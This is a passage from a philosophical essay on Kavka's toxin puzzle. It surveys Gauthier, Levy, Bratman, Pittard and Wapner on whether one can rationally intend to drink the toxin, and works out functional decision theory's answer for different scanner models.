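Her son, a Pentagon strategist, suggests setting up a penalty for not drinking. She could sign a contract that would give everything she owns to her least favourite political party if she didn't drink, or hire a hitman to kill her in that case. Her daughter points out that the billionaire's agreement forbids outside incentives. It also forbids tricks such as hiring a hypnotist or arranging to forget the relevant facts. A promise to herself wouldn't help, because she isn't one of the unusual people who never release themselves from such promises. As midnight approaches,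 she grits her teeth and mutters repeatedly that she will drink the toxin.

It is odd that she finds this so hard, because people form intentions to do things within their power many times a day, and she has an enormous incentive to form this one. She isn't too frightened of the toxin to drink it, since she would drink if the billionaire were paying for the drinking itself.

The puzzle grew out of a conversation between Kavka and the philosopher Tyler Burge about Kavka's 1978 article on nuclear deterrence, *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*. A country may be able to prevent an attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, even though retaliating after an attack would do it no good. This intention is conditional, so if it deters the enemy, the country never has to act on it. Kavka wanted to show that the same conflict arises with unconditional intentions, as in the toxin puzzle, where the time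 to drink will come whatever the person intends.

### Why she may be unable to intend it

Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, breaks Kavka's argument into steps, which come to this:

1. By tomorrow afternoon, the million will either be in her account or not, whatever she does then.
2. She will therefore have no good reason to drink, and the pain will give her a strong reason not to.
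3. She can foresee this tonight.
4. Nobody can intend to do something while believing that she will have no good reason to do it and a strong reason not to.
5. She therefore can't intend tonight to drink the toxin, and she won't get the million.

Kavka defends the claim that intentions require reasons. He thinks it is better to regard intentions as dispositions to act that are based on reasons for acting, which are features of the act or its consequences that the agent values. The million dollars is a consequence of intending to drink, not of drinking, so it gives the agent a reason to want the intention but no reason to base it on. If intentions were instead inner performances or commands to oneself, or if they were decisions and decisions were entirely under her control, she could simply watch the clock and form the intention at midnight.

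Kavka compares intending to drink the toxin with holding a belief. Suppose someone were offered a million dollars to believe that a clear sky was overcast. They would have an excellent reason to want the belief, but thinking about the money wouldn't give it to them. Kavka concludes that our reasons for acting constrain our intentions, just as our evidence constrains our beliefs.

He also says, more cautiously, that she may only find it extremely difficult to form the intention. People sometimes intend to do things they can see are pointless, out of stubbornness or habit. Levy mentions a different version of the claim, that nobody can intend to do what she knows she will not do. On this version, Kavka's argument works only if she also knows she will act rationally in the afternoon. Someone who knew that she stubbornly carried out even pointless resolutions might then be able to win the million.

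Van Hees and Roy (2007), in *Intentions, Decisions and Rationality*, draw the puzzle as a decision tree. The agent first chooses whether to form the intention and, if she does, then chooses whether to drink. Without the intention she gets neither money nor illness. If she forms it and drinks, she gets both, and if she forms it and doesn't drink, she gets only the money. The plan with the best payoff is therefore to form the intention and not drink. But van Hees and Roy also think that anyone who plans to form an intention to do something should plan to do it, and the best plan breaks this rule. They prove that whenever an agent can choose to form an intention, and having it can affect her apart from the act, one can assign payoffs that make this rule incompatible with choosing the best plan.

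Their tree treats forming the intention as something she can choose to do, which Kavka denies, but it makes the later disagreement easier to follow. If she can't plan to intend and then not drink, her best remaining plan is to intend and drink, but following that plan in the afternoon still means choosing pain over no pain. David Gauthier, Edward McClennen and Gilbert Harman hold that she will have a good reason to drink. Michael Bratman largely sides with Kavka. Levy agrees with Kavka that drinking would be irrational, but leaves open whether this makes it impossible to intend to drink. A follower of FDT can instead question whether the million is independent of what she does in the afternoon.

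### Gauthier's case for drinking

*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994) begins with a story adapted from David Hume. Two farmers would both do better if they harvested together than if each worked alone. The first farmer's crops will be ready next week and the second's a week later. The second farmer will help the first if she believes he will help her in return. But he is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so he will gain nothing by helping her once she has helped him. She is a good judge of sincerity and he is a poor liar, so he can't get her help by lying. If he thinks a rational person always does what will make his life go best from that moment on, he can't sincerely assure her that he will help, so they harvest alone and are both worse off.

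Gauthier thinks the farmer has misunderstood his reasons for acting. If the farmer wants his life to go as well as possible, he should judge a way of deliberating by everything it brings him, including the benefits of being able to give sincere assurances and the results of the acts he chooses. An act is then rational if the best way of deliberating supports it, even when a different act would leave him better off at that moment.

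Under the resulting rule, an agent should choose the best act compatible with the intentions that her earlier acts required. Giving a sincere assurance, for example, requires an intention to honour it, whereas one can buy a plane ticket to Boston without intending to fly. The agent's earlier intentions bind her only if she expects to end up better off than if she had never made the commitment.

In the toxin puzzle, drinking is the only act compatible with what the agent intended at midnight. Suppose the illness is as bad for her as losing $10,000. If she drinks, she is still $990,000 better off than if she had never formed the intention, so she should drink. She can work this out before midnight, so she can form the intention. Gauthier accepts Kavka's claim that a person can't intend to do what she believes will be irrational, but he thinks Kavka is wrong that drinking will be irrational.

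In Gauthier's version, a wealthy scholar who is good at reading people replaces the scanner, and the toxin is due at eight in the morning. Gauthier imagines that the scholar would accept a physical arrangement as proof that the agent intends to drink. The agent would spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in her mouth and a timer set to release the toxin at eight. Most people would put up with this for a million dollars. Deciding to drink would bring her the same money without the miserable night, so Gauthier argues that it must be rational too.

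This resembles the precommitment argument for leaving the $1,000 beside a full box, and it faces the same difficulty. At eight o'clock the person on the couch has no choice to make, but someone who has only made up her mind still has to pick up the glass. Gauthier expects critics to agree that she should make up her mind to drink but insist that drinking is still irrational. He replies that they must then accept a kind of rationality that she could become rich only by finding a way around. He thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin". But a critic can answer, as Joyce's two-boxer did, that one can envy such people without agreeing with their choices.

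### Failed threats and Gauthier's change of view

Gauthier had earlier defended a stronger rule. If it was rational to make a threat or give an assurance, given what the agent knew at the time, then it was rational to carry it out in any circumstances she had foreseen. He used this rule to defend nuclear deterrence. A threat might be worth making because it would probably work, and if it failed, he thought the agent should carry it out anyway.

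Gauthier gives this up in *Assure and Threaten*, with another story about farmers. Two neighbours share the upkeep of a lane, and one proposes to stop helping. The other threatens to let the lane fall into ruin if she does. If she stops anyway and he carries out his threat, he loses the use of the lane. If he had never made the threat, he would have maintained the lane alone, which he prefers to losing it. So under Gauthier's new rule he shouldn't carry out the threat, and if he knows this, he can't sincerely make it. Gauthier changed his mind because a failed threat gives the agent new information. The agent reasonably believed that threatening was the best option, and now knows that it wasn't.

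Parfit (2001) illustrates the difference with a bully who tries to enslave someone by repeatedly threatening to set off bombs. The victim reasonably expects to do best by becoming a person who ignores threats, and she becomes one. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bully threatens to blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut. Gauthier once accepted that it would be rational for her to ignore him, even though she knew this would kill them both. On his revised view, it is rational for someone to act on a disposition if they have reason to believe that acquiring it made their life go better. The victim's disposition is about to get her killed, so on this view it no longer gives her a reason to keep the coconut.

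Under both of Gauthier's rules, the person in Kavka's story should drink, because forming the intention actually made her a million dollars. The rules differ for someone who resolved to pay Omega before the coin toss and then saw tails. Under the earlier rule, she pays because she expected to gain $4,950 from her resolution. Under the later rule, she in effect updates on the result of the toss. She compares herself with someone who never made the resolution, finds that paying would leave her $100 worse off, and refuses.

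Gauthier sees that this has a drawback. In another example, the first farmer doesn't yet know what exchanging help will be worth to him. On a scale of how well his life goes, it has an 80% chance of being worth 8 and a 20% chance of being worth 0. If nobody helps, his life will rate 5. The exchange is worth 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4 to him on average, so he would like to promise his help.

The second farmer's well-being will be 9 if she harvests alone, 10 if they help each other, and 0 if she helps and he doesn't. If he promises to help only when he is lucky, she can expect 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, which is less than 9, so she will accept only an unconditional promise. But under the later rule he would break that promise if he were unlucky, because keeping it would leave him at 0 instead of 5. He therefore can't sincerely promise to help unconditionally, and both lose a deal that was good for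 them in expectation. This is the same problem as the mugging, except that an ordinary neighbour replaces Omega.

Gauthier tries to recover some of these benefits by letting agents commit to whole policies. For instance, a firm may have a policy of retaliating when competitors cut their prices. He thinks the firm should retaliate even on an occasion when this loses money, as long as it is still better off than if it had never had the policy. This doesn't help someone who meets Omega once and loses, because she has no gains from other occasions.

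In a later essay, *Rethinking the Toxin Puzzle* (1998), Gauthier still recommends drinking. As Levy describes his position, the agent has reason to abandon the plan only if carrying it out would leave her worse off than never having planned to drink. Gauthier also argues that she can't convince herself that she has a reason to drink by considering how profitable this belief would be, because believing something means taking it to be true. Although he thinks the benefits of an intention can give her a reason to form it and carry it out, he denies that the benefits of a belief make it more plausible. He therefore has to show that she really has a reason to drink, not only that she would profit from thinking so.

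### Resolute planners

McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) supports drinking with a theory of how people should carry out plans. He contrasts three kinds of planner. A myopic planner sets out to win the million without considering what she will want tomorrow. A sophisticated planner predicts her later preferences and adopts only plans she expects to want to follow. In Kavka's story, she foresees that she won't want to drink. She would normally bind herself in advance, but the agreement forbids this, so she gets nothing. A resolute planner adopts the plan that is best overall and carries it out even if she would by then prefer to do something else. She wins the million dollars and suffers a day of pain.

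McClennen describes the puzzle as a coordination problem within one person. This description slightly favors his side, because two people who arrange to meet each want to go where the other goes. The person in the afternoon doesn't want to match the plan she made at midnight, since she does better by departing from it, which makes her more like the farmer whose crops are already in.

In a chapter also called *The Toxin Puzzle* (1998), Harman notes that the million would be easier to earn if the billionaire paid only for drinking. The agent would then plainly have a reason to drink, and could base her intention on it. Harman asks whether she has any reason to drink when the intention alone earns the money. Levy lists him with Gauthier and McClennen among those who think she can earn the money because drinking would be rational.

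### Levy's case against drinking

Levy calls this view the Rationalist Solution. It depends on the principle that if it is rational to intend an act in certain expected circumstances, then it is rational to perform the act when those circumstances arise, whatever one prefers by then. Usually an intention is rational because the act is, but under this principle the act becomes rational because the intention was. Levy accepts that it would be rational to intend to drink, given the million, but he denies that this makes it rational to drink.

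He first considers whether an intention might be a kind of promise to oneself. He thinks a promise a person makes to herself purely to get rich doesn't create a moral duty, though it might give her a practical reason to follow a plan she made for her own benefit. But by the afternoon, not drinking the toxin serves her interests better, so the prospect of pain outweighs this reason.

His main target is Gauthier's comparison of whole courses of action. Gauthier compares intending and drinking with not intending at all, and the first is clearly better. One objection is that a third sequence, intending to drink and then not drinking, is better still. Gauthier replies that this isn't a course of action, because nobody can plan it. That explains why she can't aim at it before midnight, but by the afternoon she has already sincerely formed the intention, and she needs no plan to leave the toxin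 in its vial.

Levy's own objection is that Gauthier judges courses of action and individual acts by different standards. Gauthier calls the course of intending to drink and then drinking rational because its outcome is better than that of the alternative course. Levy thinks one should judge the act of drinking the same way, by comparing its outcome with that of not drinking. The course leaves the agent better off by a million dollars less a day of pain, but the act itself only adds the day of pain. Levy concludes that a rational course of action can include an irrational act, and he sees nothing incoherent in this.

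This argument isn't conclusive, because people often judge rules and acts by different standards. Someone might judge a tax law by its effects on the country but judge each person's tax bill by whether it follows the law. Gauthier could similarly judge ways of deliberating by their effects and individual acts by whether good deliberation supports them.

Levy also says that Gauthier offers no explicit argument for letting the course of action settle whether the act is rational. This is somewhat unfair to *Assure and Threaten*, where Gauthier argues that truth is a standard for beliefs that doesn't depend on how people form them, but that there is no reason to suppose single acts have a comparable standard. If they don't, it makes sense to judge acts by the deliberation behind them, and to prefer an account of deliberation that doesn't defeat the agent's own aims. Levy can reply that an account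 of rationality may be correct even if following it sometimes leaves the agent worse off. Gauthier agrees that a false belief can benefit the person who holds it.

Even if Levy is right about drinking, Kavka still has to show that the agent can't intend to drink the toxin. Levy notes that one could also resist Kavka by showing directly that the agent can form the intention, or by showing that she can drink the toxin and can therefore intend to.

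### Bratman's no-regret condition

Bratman, who disagrees with Gauthier about the toxin, is best known for a theory of intentions as parts of plans. He notes in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1998) that people settle on partial plans in advance and fill in the details as they go. These plans help them organise their own activities and coordinate with others, but would be of little use if people constantly reconsidered them. A rational agent therefore normally sticks to an intention unless something unforeseen happens. Nothing unforeseen happens in Kavka's story, so one might expect Bratman to recommend drinking.

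His reason for not doing so comes from comparing the toxin with ordinary temptation. Suppose someone resolves in the evening to get up at six and go for a run. She knows that when the alarm rings she will prefer to stay in bed, and that by nine she will wish she had run. If what is rational depends on her preference at six, she should stay in bed, and a sophisticated planner wouldn't make the resolution. If it depends on her preference the evening before, she should run, but by the same reasoning the person in Kavka's story should drink.

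Bratman finds both answers unsatisfactory, as Alberts explains in *Bratman on Intending*. Sophistication can't account for cases where someone should stick to her intention despite her current preference. Resolution makes it too hard for her to change her mind when she reconsiders her options. MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes compare a strongly resolute agent to a machine locked into its plan.

Bratman therefore adds a no-regret condition, which requires that when the plan is over, the agent will be glad if she stuck to her resolution and will regret it if she didn't. The runner meets this condition, but the person with the toxin fails both parts of it. If she drinks, she will look back on a day of pain that brought her nothing, and if she doesn't, she will have a million dollars and nothing to regret. She therefore has no reason to stick to her intention in the afternoon. Bratman also holds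 that people can't rationally form an intention they expect they should abandon when the time comes, so she can't rationally form hers at midnight either. This is close to Kavka's conclusion.

Gauthier might object that the drinker will be glad of her plan because it made her rich. But she would be just as rich if she had abandoned it at noon. Bratman compares carrying out the plan with dropping it, whereas Gauthier compares carrying it out with never having had it. Both comparisons imply that the runner should run. They differ about the toxin because the drinker gets the money before she drinks. Bratman's comparison also implies that someone who resolved to pay Omega and then saw tails should keep her money, since she won't be glad afterwards that she paid.

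A weakness of the no-regret condition is that people regret different things. Someone who agreed with Gauthier might be ashamed of not drinking the toxin and proud of drinking it. If any sincere regret counts, she meets the condition and can drink. Unless Bratman can exclude regrets that already assume she ought to have followed through, the condition can't settle whether she should.

In *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010), Hinchman offers a counterexample to Bratman's account and revises it. He thinks commitment involves a third point of view, besides those of the person forming an intention and the person later acting on it. From this third point of view, the person looks back on how the other two were related and whether it made sense to trust the intention. In an earlier article, he nonetheless agreed with Kavka about the toxin. Levy quotes him from that article as saying that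 one can't form the intention to drink "without ignorance, manifest irrationality or external measures".

### A toxin offered again and again

In *Evil and God's Toxin Puzzle*, Pittard accepts Kavka's conclusion about a single offer but thinks that repeating the offer changes the answer. He applies the puzzle to the view, held by some theists, that God allows people's bad choices to cause harm so that people can be truly responsible for preventing it. But once somebody has chosen badly, it is too late for anyone to be responsible for preventing that harm. Allowing it is then like drinking the toxin, because God seems to have no reason left to do so.

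Pittard adds a coin to match this situation. If it lands heads, the billionaire pays the agent nothing and offers her a toxin that causes a minute of nausea. If it lands tails, he gives her a million dollars, but only if she would have drunk the toxin on heads. This is counterfactual mugging with the sides of the coin reversed and nausea in place of the $100. Pittard thinks that if the coin is tossed only once, she can't rationally drink on heads, so she can't win the million on tails.

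Now suppose that the billionaire will repeat the offer a large but indefinite number of times, and that the first toss lands heads. Eve, who follows EDT, expects to make the same choice whenever she faces the same situation. She drinks, because drinking now is good evidence that she would also drink after later tosses that land heads, and therefore that she will receive a million dollars whenever the coin lands tails.

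The right choice for Carl, who follows CDT, is less clear. Pittard suggests that drinking now might cause him to be willing to drink later, because someone who decides on reflection to do something endorses doing it in relevantly similar situations, and that endorsement may last. But standard CDT tells Carl to consider what difference his act makes. If Carl is perfectly rational, he will decide after each toss by weighing the costs and benefits he then faces, and drinking today won't change those. Drinking therefore makes no difference to what he would do later, so he refuses every time and never receives any money.

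Pittard thinks this is a mistake and argues against the reasoning behind it with a case he calls the Button Game. Gavin and Hilda sit in separate rooms, each with a button that gives a mildly painful shock. If at least one of them presses, each receives a million dollars. Both are perfectly rational and certain that the other is too. It seems obvious that Gavin should press. But if pressing is the rational choice, he can be certain that Hilda will press, so pressing would gain him nothing but a shock. CDT therefore can't consistently recommend pressing, and it can't consistently recommend not pressing either, because then Hilda wouldn't press and Gavin should. Pittard takes this as a good reason to reject the principle that an agent has no reason to help bring about something she is certain will happen anyway.

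The difficulty depends heavily on that certainty. Suppose that avoiding the shock is worth $100 to Gavin. If he thinks there is more than one chance in 10,000 that Hilda won't press, pressing is worth it by ordinary causal reasoning. The repeated toxin case is similar. Suppose that a minute of nausea is as bad as losing $10. Even with only one more toss to come, Carl should drink if doing so raises the chance that he would drink next time by more than 1 in 50,000, since 0.5 × $1,000,000 ÷ 50,000 = $10. People's choices usually affect their habits by more than that. So the repeated case is a problem for CDT mainly when the agent is so rational that nothing she does can affect how she will choose later.

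Pittard's own explanation also relies on a causal connection between the agent's choices. He considers a version in which the billionaire erases her memory after each toss and returns her brain to its earlier state. Drinking then cannot affect what she would do later, so she has no causal reason to drink. Eve would still drink, because her choice would still be evidence of how she would choose after later tosses.

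His solution also doesn't extend to every offer in a series. Suppose the billionaire replaces the usual green toxin on one toss with a red one that causes two minutes of nausea. Once the coin has landed heads and the red toxin is in front of her, a policy of drinking only green toxins will earn her just as much in future. She will therefore refuse the red one, and because the billionaire pays on tails only if she would have drunk, she can't win the million on that toss. She also has no reason to drink on a toss she knows is the last, since there are no later tosses on which drinking could earn her anything. If she also knows which toss comes just before the last, she has no reason to drink on that one, and the same reasoning works back to the first. Pittard avoids this by leaving the number of tosses indefinite, but Kavka's billionaire makes his offer only once.

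## The toxin puzzle under functional decision theory

On Pittard's account, drinking makes sense only when there is a long series of offers. A follower of FDT may have a reason to drink after a single offer if the scanner's finding at midnight depends on what her decision function returns the next afternoon. Kavka's story doesn't settle whether it does. FDT ranks the outputs of a decision function. Drinking the toxin and pouring it away are plainly outputs, but it isn't obvious that an intention is one.

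Nobody appears to have published an analysis of the toxin puzzle using FDT's formula. The nearest formal treatment is Spohn's *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), which defends drinking from within CDT. We therefore have to derive FDT's advice ourselves, and it depends on the graph we draw. The scanner might respond to the later act, to a separate state of mind at midnight, or to an intention that includes a belief about the act. We assume in each case that the day of pain is as bad as losing $10,000.

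### A scanner that predicts the deed

Suppose the scanner examines Fiona's brain at midnight and works out whether she will drink the toxin. The money arrives in the morning, so by the afternoon she knows whether she has been paid, and her policy specifies what she does in each case. Assume the scanner predicts what she would do if paid, just as the predictor in the transparent Newcomb problem predicts what the agent would do on seeing box B full. In the graph, arrows then run from FDT(P,G,paid) to the scan and to her act, and from the scan to the million.

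If the scanner is perfect, setting the node to "drink" gives her the million and the pain, which together are worth $990,000. Setting it to "pour away" gives her nothing, so she drinks.

Suppose the scanner is right with probability *p*. If her line reads "drink", she gets $990,000 when the scanner is right. When it is wrong, she finds an empty account and leaves the toxin alone, so drinking is worth *p* × $990,000. If her line reads "pour away", she gets $1,000,000 only when the scanner is wrong, so pouring the toxin away is worth (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000. Drinking is better when *p* is above about 0.503. With a scanner that is right 99% of the time, drinking is worth $980,100 and pouring the toxin away is worth $10,000.

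A stricter billionaire might pay only people who would drink even if the money did not arrive, since Kavka's offer is for an intention to drink, not an intention to drink if paid. Drinking is then worth *p* × $1,000,000 − $10,000, and the threshold rises to 0.505, the same as in counterfactual mugging, because in both cases the prize is 100 times the cost.

Carl and Eve both update on finding the million in the account. Each then compares $1,000,000 with $990,000 and pours the toxin away. A good scanner predicts this, so they almost never find the million.

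Kavka starts from the claim that the money will be there or not, whatever the agent does in the afternoon. He is appealing to dominance, the principle that one option beats another if it is sometimes better and never worse with the rest of the world held fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares reply to such appeals that the two sides disagree about what to hold fixed. On their view, supposing that Fiona pours the toxin away while an accurate scan still shows that she will drink is like supposing that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. If she instead holds fixed the match between the scan and her function, drinking dominates.

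They conclude that every theory has its own version of dominance, so dominance can't decide between theories. Kavka's first step therefore has no independent force, and Carl can equally reject Fiona's version of dominance.

### A state of mind she can produce at will

The scanner might instead read something Fiona can do at midnight regardless of what she does later, such as an inner act of resolving. In that case she makes two decisions, so the graph has one node for her output at midnight and another for her output in the afternoon. Only the midnight node has an arrow to the scan.

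Setting the midnight node to "resolve" gains her $1,000,000, and setting the afternoon node to "drink" loses her $10,000 and changes nothing else. So she resolves to drink, collects the million and pours the toxin away. Carl and Eve do the same, and this is also the best plan in van Hees and Roy's decision tree.

If intentions were like this, there would be no puzzle, but Kavka rejects this view. The graph could still describe a real machine. A scanner that detects the brain activity that usually accompanies resolve might be triggered by gritting her teeth and muttering, and if so, she should do that.

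Fiona may not know which kind of scanner she faces. Let *r* be her probability that the result follows her afternoon output, and suppose that otherwise the scanner responds to a resolution she can make at will. If she resolves and later drinks, she gets $990,000 either way. If she resolves and pours the toxin away, she gets (1 − *r*) × $1,000,000 on average. Drinking is better when *r* is above 0.01, so she should abstain only if she is more than 99% sure that the scanner would not detect her plan to abstain.

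### An intention that requires a belief

A more plausible view is that nobody can intend to do something she believes she won't do. Suppose that to intend to drink, Fiona must settle on drinking and believe that she will. Suppose also that she forms this belief by thinking through what she would do with the vial in front of her and the money in the bank. Her belief then depends on the same function as her later act. An arrow runs from the afternoon node to her belief, and from there to her intention and the scan.

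The difference between this view and the previous one lies in the second row:

| At midnight | In the afternoon, if paid | She can resolve at will | Intending requires belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settles on drinking | Drinks | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Settles on drinking | Pours it away | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Doesn't settle on it | Drinks | $0 | $0 |
| Doesn't settle on it | Pours it away | $0 | $0 |

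If Fiona's function returns "pour away", she foresees this at midnight, fails to form the intention and gets nothing. If it returns "drink", she can form the intention and earn $990,000. FDT therefore recommends drinking. If her forecast of herself is right with probability *p*, the calculation and the threshold of about 0.503 are the same as for a scanner that predicts her action.

FDT's published formula fills in one line of the rulebook at a time, so the value of each of her two decisions depends on the other. If she were certain that she would pour the toxin away, settling on drinking would gain her nothing, and if she were certain that she wouldn't settle on drinking, the afternoon line would make no difference. Any doubt breaks these ties in favour of settling on drinking and then drinking. The version of FDT that chooses whole policies picks the top row directly. Dai's two copies faced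 a similar difficulty, but here it arises between one person's decisions at midnight and in the afternoon.

Subtracting $1,000,000 from every outcome turns the toxin puzzle into Parfit's hitchhiker with a fee of $10,000 instead of $1,000. Drinking the toxin corresponds to paying the driver, and not getting the million corresponds to being left in the desert. As with the transparent boxes, anyone who judges the two cases differently needs a reason besides the payoffs. One possible reason is that the hitchhiker owes her rescuer something, whereas the billionaire doesn't mind if no one drinks the toxin.

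Goldstein (2003), in *Examining boxing and toxin*, describes the torment of someone who wants to be a one-boxer by temperament when the predictor examines her, and then to undergo an unplanned change and take both boxes. He thinks Kavka's agent is in a similar position. If the scanner predicts whether she will drink the toxin, it will predict the change and she won't get the money. If it reads her intention instead, she will get the money if she sincerely expects to drink, even if she later unexpectedly doesn't. But she can't plan an unexpected change, so it would be luck rather than one of her options.

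Goldstein and Cave, in *A Unified Pyrrhonian Resolution of the Toxin Problem*, treat both puzzles as quandaries with no reasoned escape. But Fiona can reason her way into drinking, if one accepts her account of reasons. Kavka holds that the million gives her no reason to drink, because it isn't a consequence of drinking. Fiona counts as a reason anything that depends on the output of her function, including the million. She foresees that she will have a reason to drink, believes that she will drink, and can therefore intend to. Carl foresees that he will have no such reason, so he can't form the intention.

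Both of them predict their own behaviour correctly, so we can't use the model to tell whose account of reasons is right. A defender of Kavka might compare Fiona to someone who loosens her standards of evidence to earn a million dollars for believing that a clear sky is overcast. Fiona can answer that she counted such reasons before she heard of the offer. This rules out opportunism, though she still has to defend her standard.

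### Wapner's model and Andreou's hybrid

In *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, Wapner (2024) replaces Kavka's scanner with an imperfect lie detector. On Tuesday the agent states whether she intends to drink the toxin, and the detector tests whether she is telling the truth. If the result indicates that she intends to drink, she receives the money on Wednesday. She is due to drink the toxin on Thursday.

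His formulas use *M* for the value of the money, *T* for the cost of the pain, *a* for the probability that the detector accepts a true statement, and *b* for the probability that it catches a lie:

| | Tells the truth | Lies |
|---|---|---|
| Intends to drink | *aM* − *T* | *bM* − *T* |
| Intends not to drink | (1 − *a*)*M* | (1 − *b*)*M* |

In Wapner's example, the pain costs $100,000, *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.8. Someone who intends to drink can expect $800,000 if she says so and $700,000 if she lies. Someone who doesn't intend to drink can expect $100,000 if she admits it and $200,000 if she lies. The best option is to intend to drink and say so.

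The formulas subtract the full cost of the pain for everyone who intends to drink. Wapner therefore treats intending and drinking as a single choice, so his model's arithmetic is nearly the same as FDT's. If the pain costs $10,000 and the detector is equally good at recognising truths and lies, intending to drink is better whenever the detector's accuracy is above 0.505. This is the same threshold as for the strict billionaire, because Wapner's agent drinks even when the detector's mistake has left her without the money.

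Wapner nevertheless calls his model's advice irrational, because he agrees with Kavka that the agent will have no reason to drink and so can't honestly intend to. He thinks her best hope is to lie and get away with it, and suggests that she might do better if she irrationally believed that her actions could affect the past.

Fiona drinks without any such belief. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that an FDT agent who understands physics knows that no signal travels from her act back to the prediction. Fiona might be irrational for some other reason, but Wapner doesn't give one.

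His objection is also hard to reconcile with his model. If someone can intend to drink and then abstain, the table leaves out her best option. If she can't, choosing to intend commits her to drinking, and pouring the toxin away on Thursday isn't among the options he compares.

He illustrates the link between the two with a golf swing, an example from Hoefer and colleagues. The follow-through comes after the ball has left the club, so it can't affect the ball's flight. But a golfer who knows that an injury will prevent her from following through can't make the proper swing. This fits the view that intending requires belief. But the example makes following through look easier than it is for Kavka's agent, because a golfer has only a fraction of a second to stop and the agent has all morning to reconsider.

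Wapner puts the accuracy of current lie detection at 70–80%, well above the threshold, and notes that somebody could therefore run the experiment, though he knows of no one who has. With 75% accuracy and pain as bad as losing $10,000, someone who intends to drink could expect $740,000, against $250,000 for someone who doesn't. The experiment might show whether people think they must drink to make their intention genuine, but not whether drinking is rational.

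*The Newxin puzzle* (2008), by Chrisoula Andreou, combines Newcomb's problem with the toxin puzzle. Her target is a proposal to revise the standard picture of rationality because being rational, under that picture, sometimes hinders success. She argues that the proposal leads to a more radical revision than people in the debate had supposed.

FDT shows how far such a revision can go. Its calculation for a scanner that predicts whether the agent will drink doesn't include intention. Under the same formula, Fiona should leave $1,000 beside a full box and pay Omega after tails. Someone who recommends drinking because people need to rely on their own plans may not want to accept those other recommendations. Yudkowsky and Soares list Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* among the works that anticipated their theory, yet Gauthier's rule doesn't extend to paying Omega.

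### Whether the scanner tracks her decision function

If the scanner predicts whether Fiona will drink the toxin, her reason to drink it holds only if the scan's result depends on her decision function. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill gives three reasons to doubt this kind of dependence.

He points out that a predictor can do well without running or representing the agent's algorithm. For example, Scots might tend to one-box and the English to two-box, and the predictor might know only where the agent comes from. Or she might have painted the transparent box in the agent's favourite colour, knowing that he will struggle to leave it behind. On the most natural reading, FDT treats these as mere correlations and recommends two-boxing.

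A brain scanner could work similarly. Suppose engineers scanned thousands of volunteers, recorded who later drank, and built a machine that compares each new brain with those records. It might predict 99% of volunteers correctly. But if nothing in the records depends on Fiona's function, supposing that she pours the toxin away doesn't change the machine's result. She should then pour it away and avoid $10,000 worth of pain.

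Some commenters on MacAskill's critique accept this consequence. If the predictor fills the box only for Scots, an English player can't get the million by leaving $1,000 behind. Demski adds that a correlation may involve some hidden dependence. Suppose one Scot in ten grew up with a fairy tale that influences how they choose, and the agent is among them. If she supposes that she chooses differently, she may have to suppose that the others who grew up with it do too, which would slightly change what a predictor should expect of Scots.

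The same could be true of the volunteers. Suppose the machine awards the million with a chance equal to the share of similar volunteers who drank, and a fraction *f* of them reasoned exactly as Fiona does. If her function returned "pour away" instead of "drink", her chance of the million would fall by *f*. When *f* is above 0.01, her expected loss is more than the $10,000 she saves, so even a machine that uses only records can give her a reason to drink.

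People who learn how a crude predictor works can also make it less accurate. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026), the post that introduced pragmatic FDT, notes that Scots who understand how a nationality-based predictor works can take both boxes and still get the million. A scanner based only on records of past volunteers would likewise be wrong about Fiona if she knew how it worked and poured the toxin away. Kavka's agent has no doubt that the scanner will read her correctly. If its reading is supposed to match what she does, even when she understands the scanner, it can't be based only on those records.

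MacAskill's second objection is that small physical changes can abruptly reverse FDT's advice. He imagines a physical state that makes someone likely to one-box and also, through some blind mechanism, puts money in the box. FDT would recommend two-boxing. If another agent instead inspects the state and fills the box when she sees that it will lead to one-boxing, FDT's supporters will presumably recommend one-boxing. MacAskill asks why adding an observer should matter so much. There could be a long series of cases between the blind mechanism and a sophisticated predictor, and FDT's advice has to change somewhere in it. Kavka's scanner belongs in this series because it is a machine that inspects a brain state and triggers a payment.

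Commenters reply that any theory that picks the best option can change its recommendation abruptly. If the price of a hotel room rises a penny at a time, at some point a traveller switches to another hotel. This answers only part of the objection. The hotel's price changes gradually and only the traveller's choice changes abruptly, whereas MacAskill suspects that the dependence itself appears all at once. Uncertainty about the scanner and partial dependence, as with the volunteers, both allow the value of drinking to change gradually, but neither shows how much a given machine depends on Fiona's function.

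One commenter denies that adding an observer creates any dependence by itself, because the physical state comes before the decision and doesn't depend on it. That seems correct, but every midnight scan measures a brain state that comes before the afternoon's decision. What matters is how someone uses the measurements. In *Newcomb's Problem*, edited by Arif Ahmed, Gallow describes a version of the problem in which an evil genius scanned the agent's brain years ago and then predicted her choice. The prediction depends on the agent's function if the genius used the scan to work out how the agent would reason, but it may not if the genius only looked for a telltale pattern.

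The proponent of pragmatic FDT agrees that the advice can change, and thinks it can change more than once. On this view, an agent should take both boxes when the predictor knows only her nationality, and usually when the predictor is a perceptive human. She should take one box when the predictor simulates her. But if she can tell whether she is in the simulation, she should take one box if she is and both if she isn't.

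Kavka's agent has a similar advantage simply because she knows at midnight that it is midnight. If the scanner examined only how she reasons then, she should reason differently at midnight than in the afternoon. To prevent this, the scanner has to predict how she would reason once the money is in the bank.

MacAskill's third objection is that there is no fact about which algorithm a physical system runs. In addition to his example of the two calculators, he notes that on most accounts of computation a single process runs many algorithms, depending on how one maps its states onto symbols. Some part of the US economy might happen to match Fiona's decision function. Supposing that the function had a different output would then mean supposing a different economy, and the effects of that difference could outweigh the million dollars.

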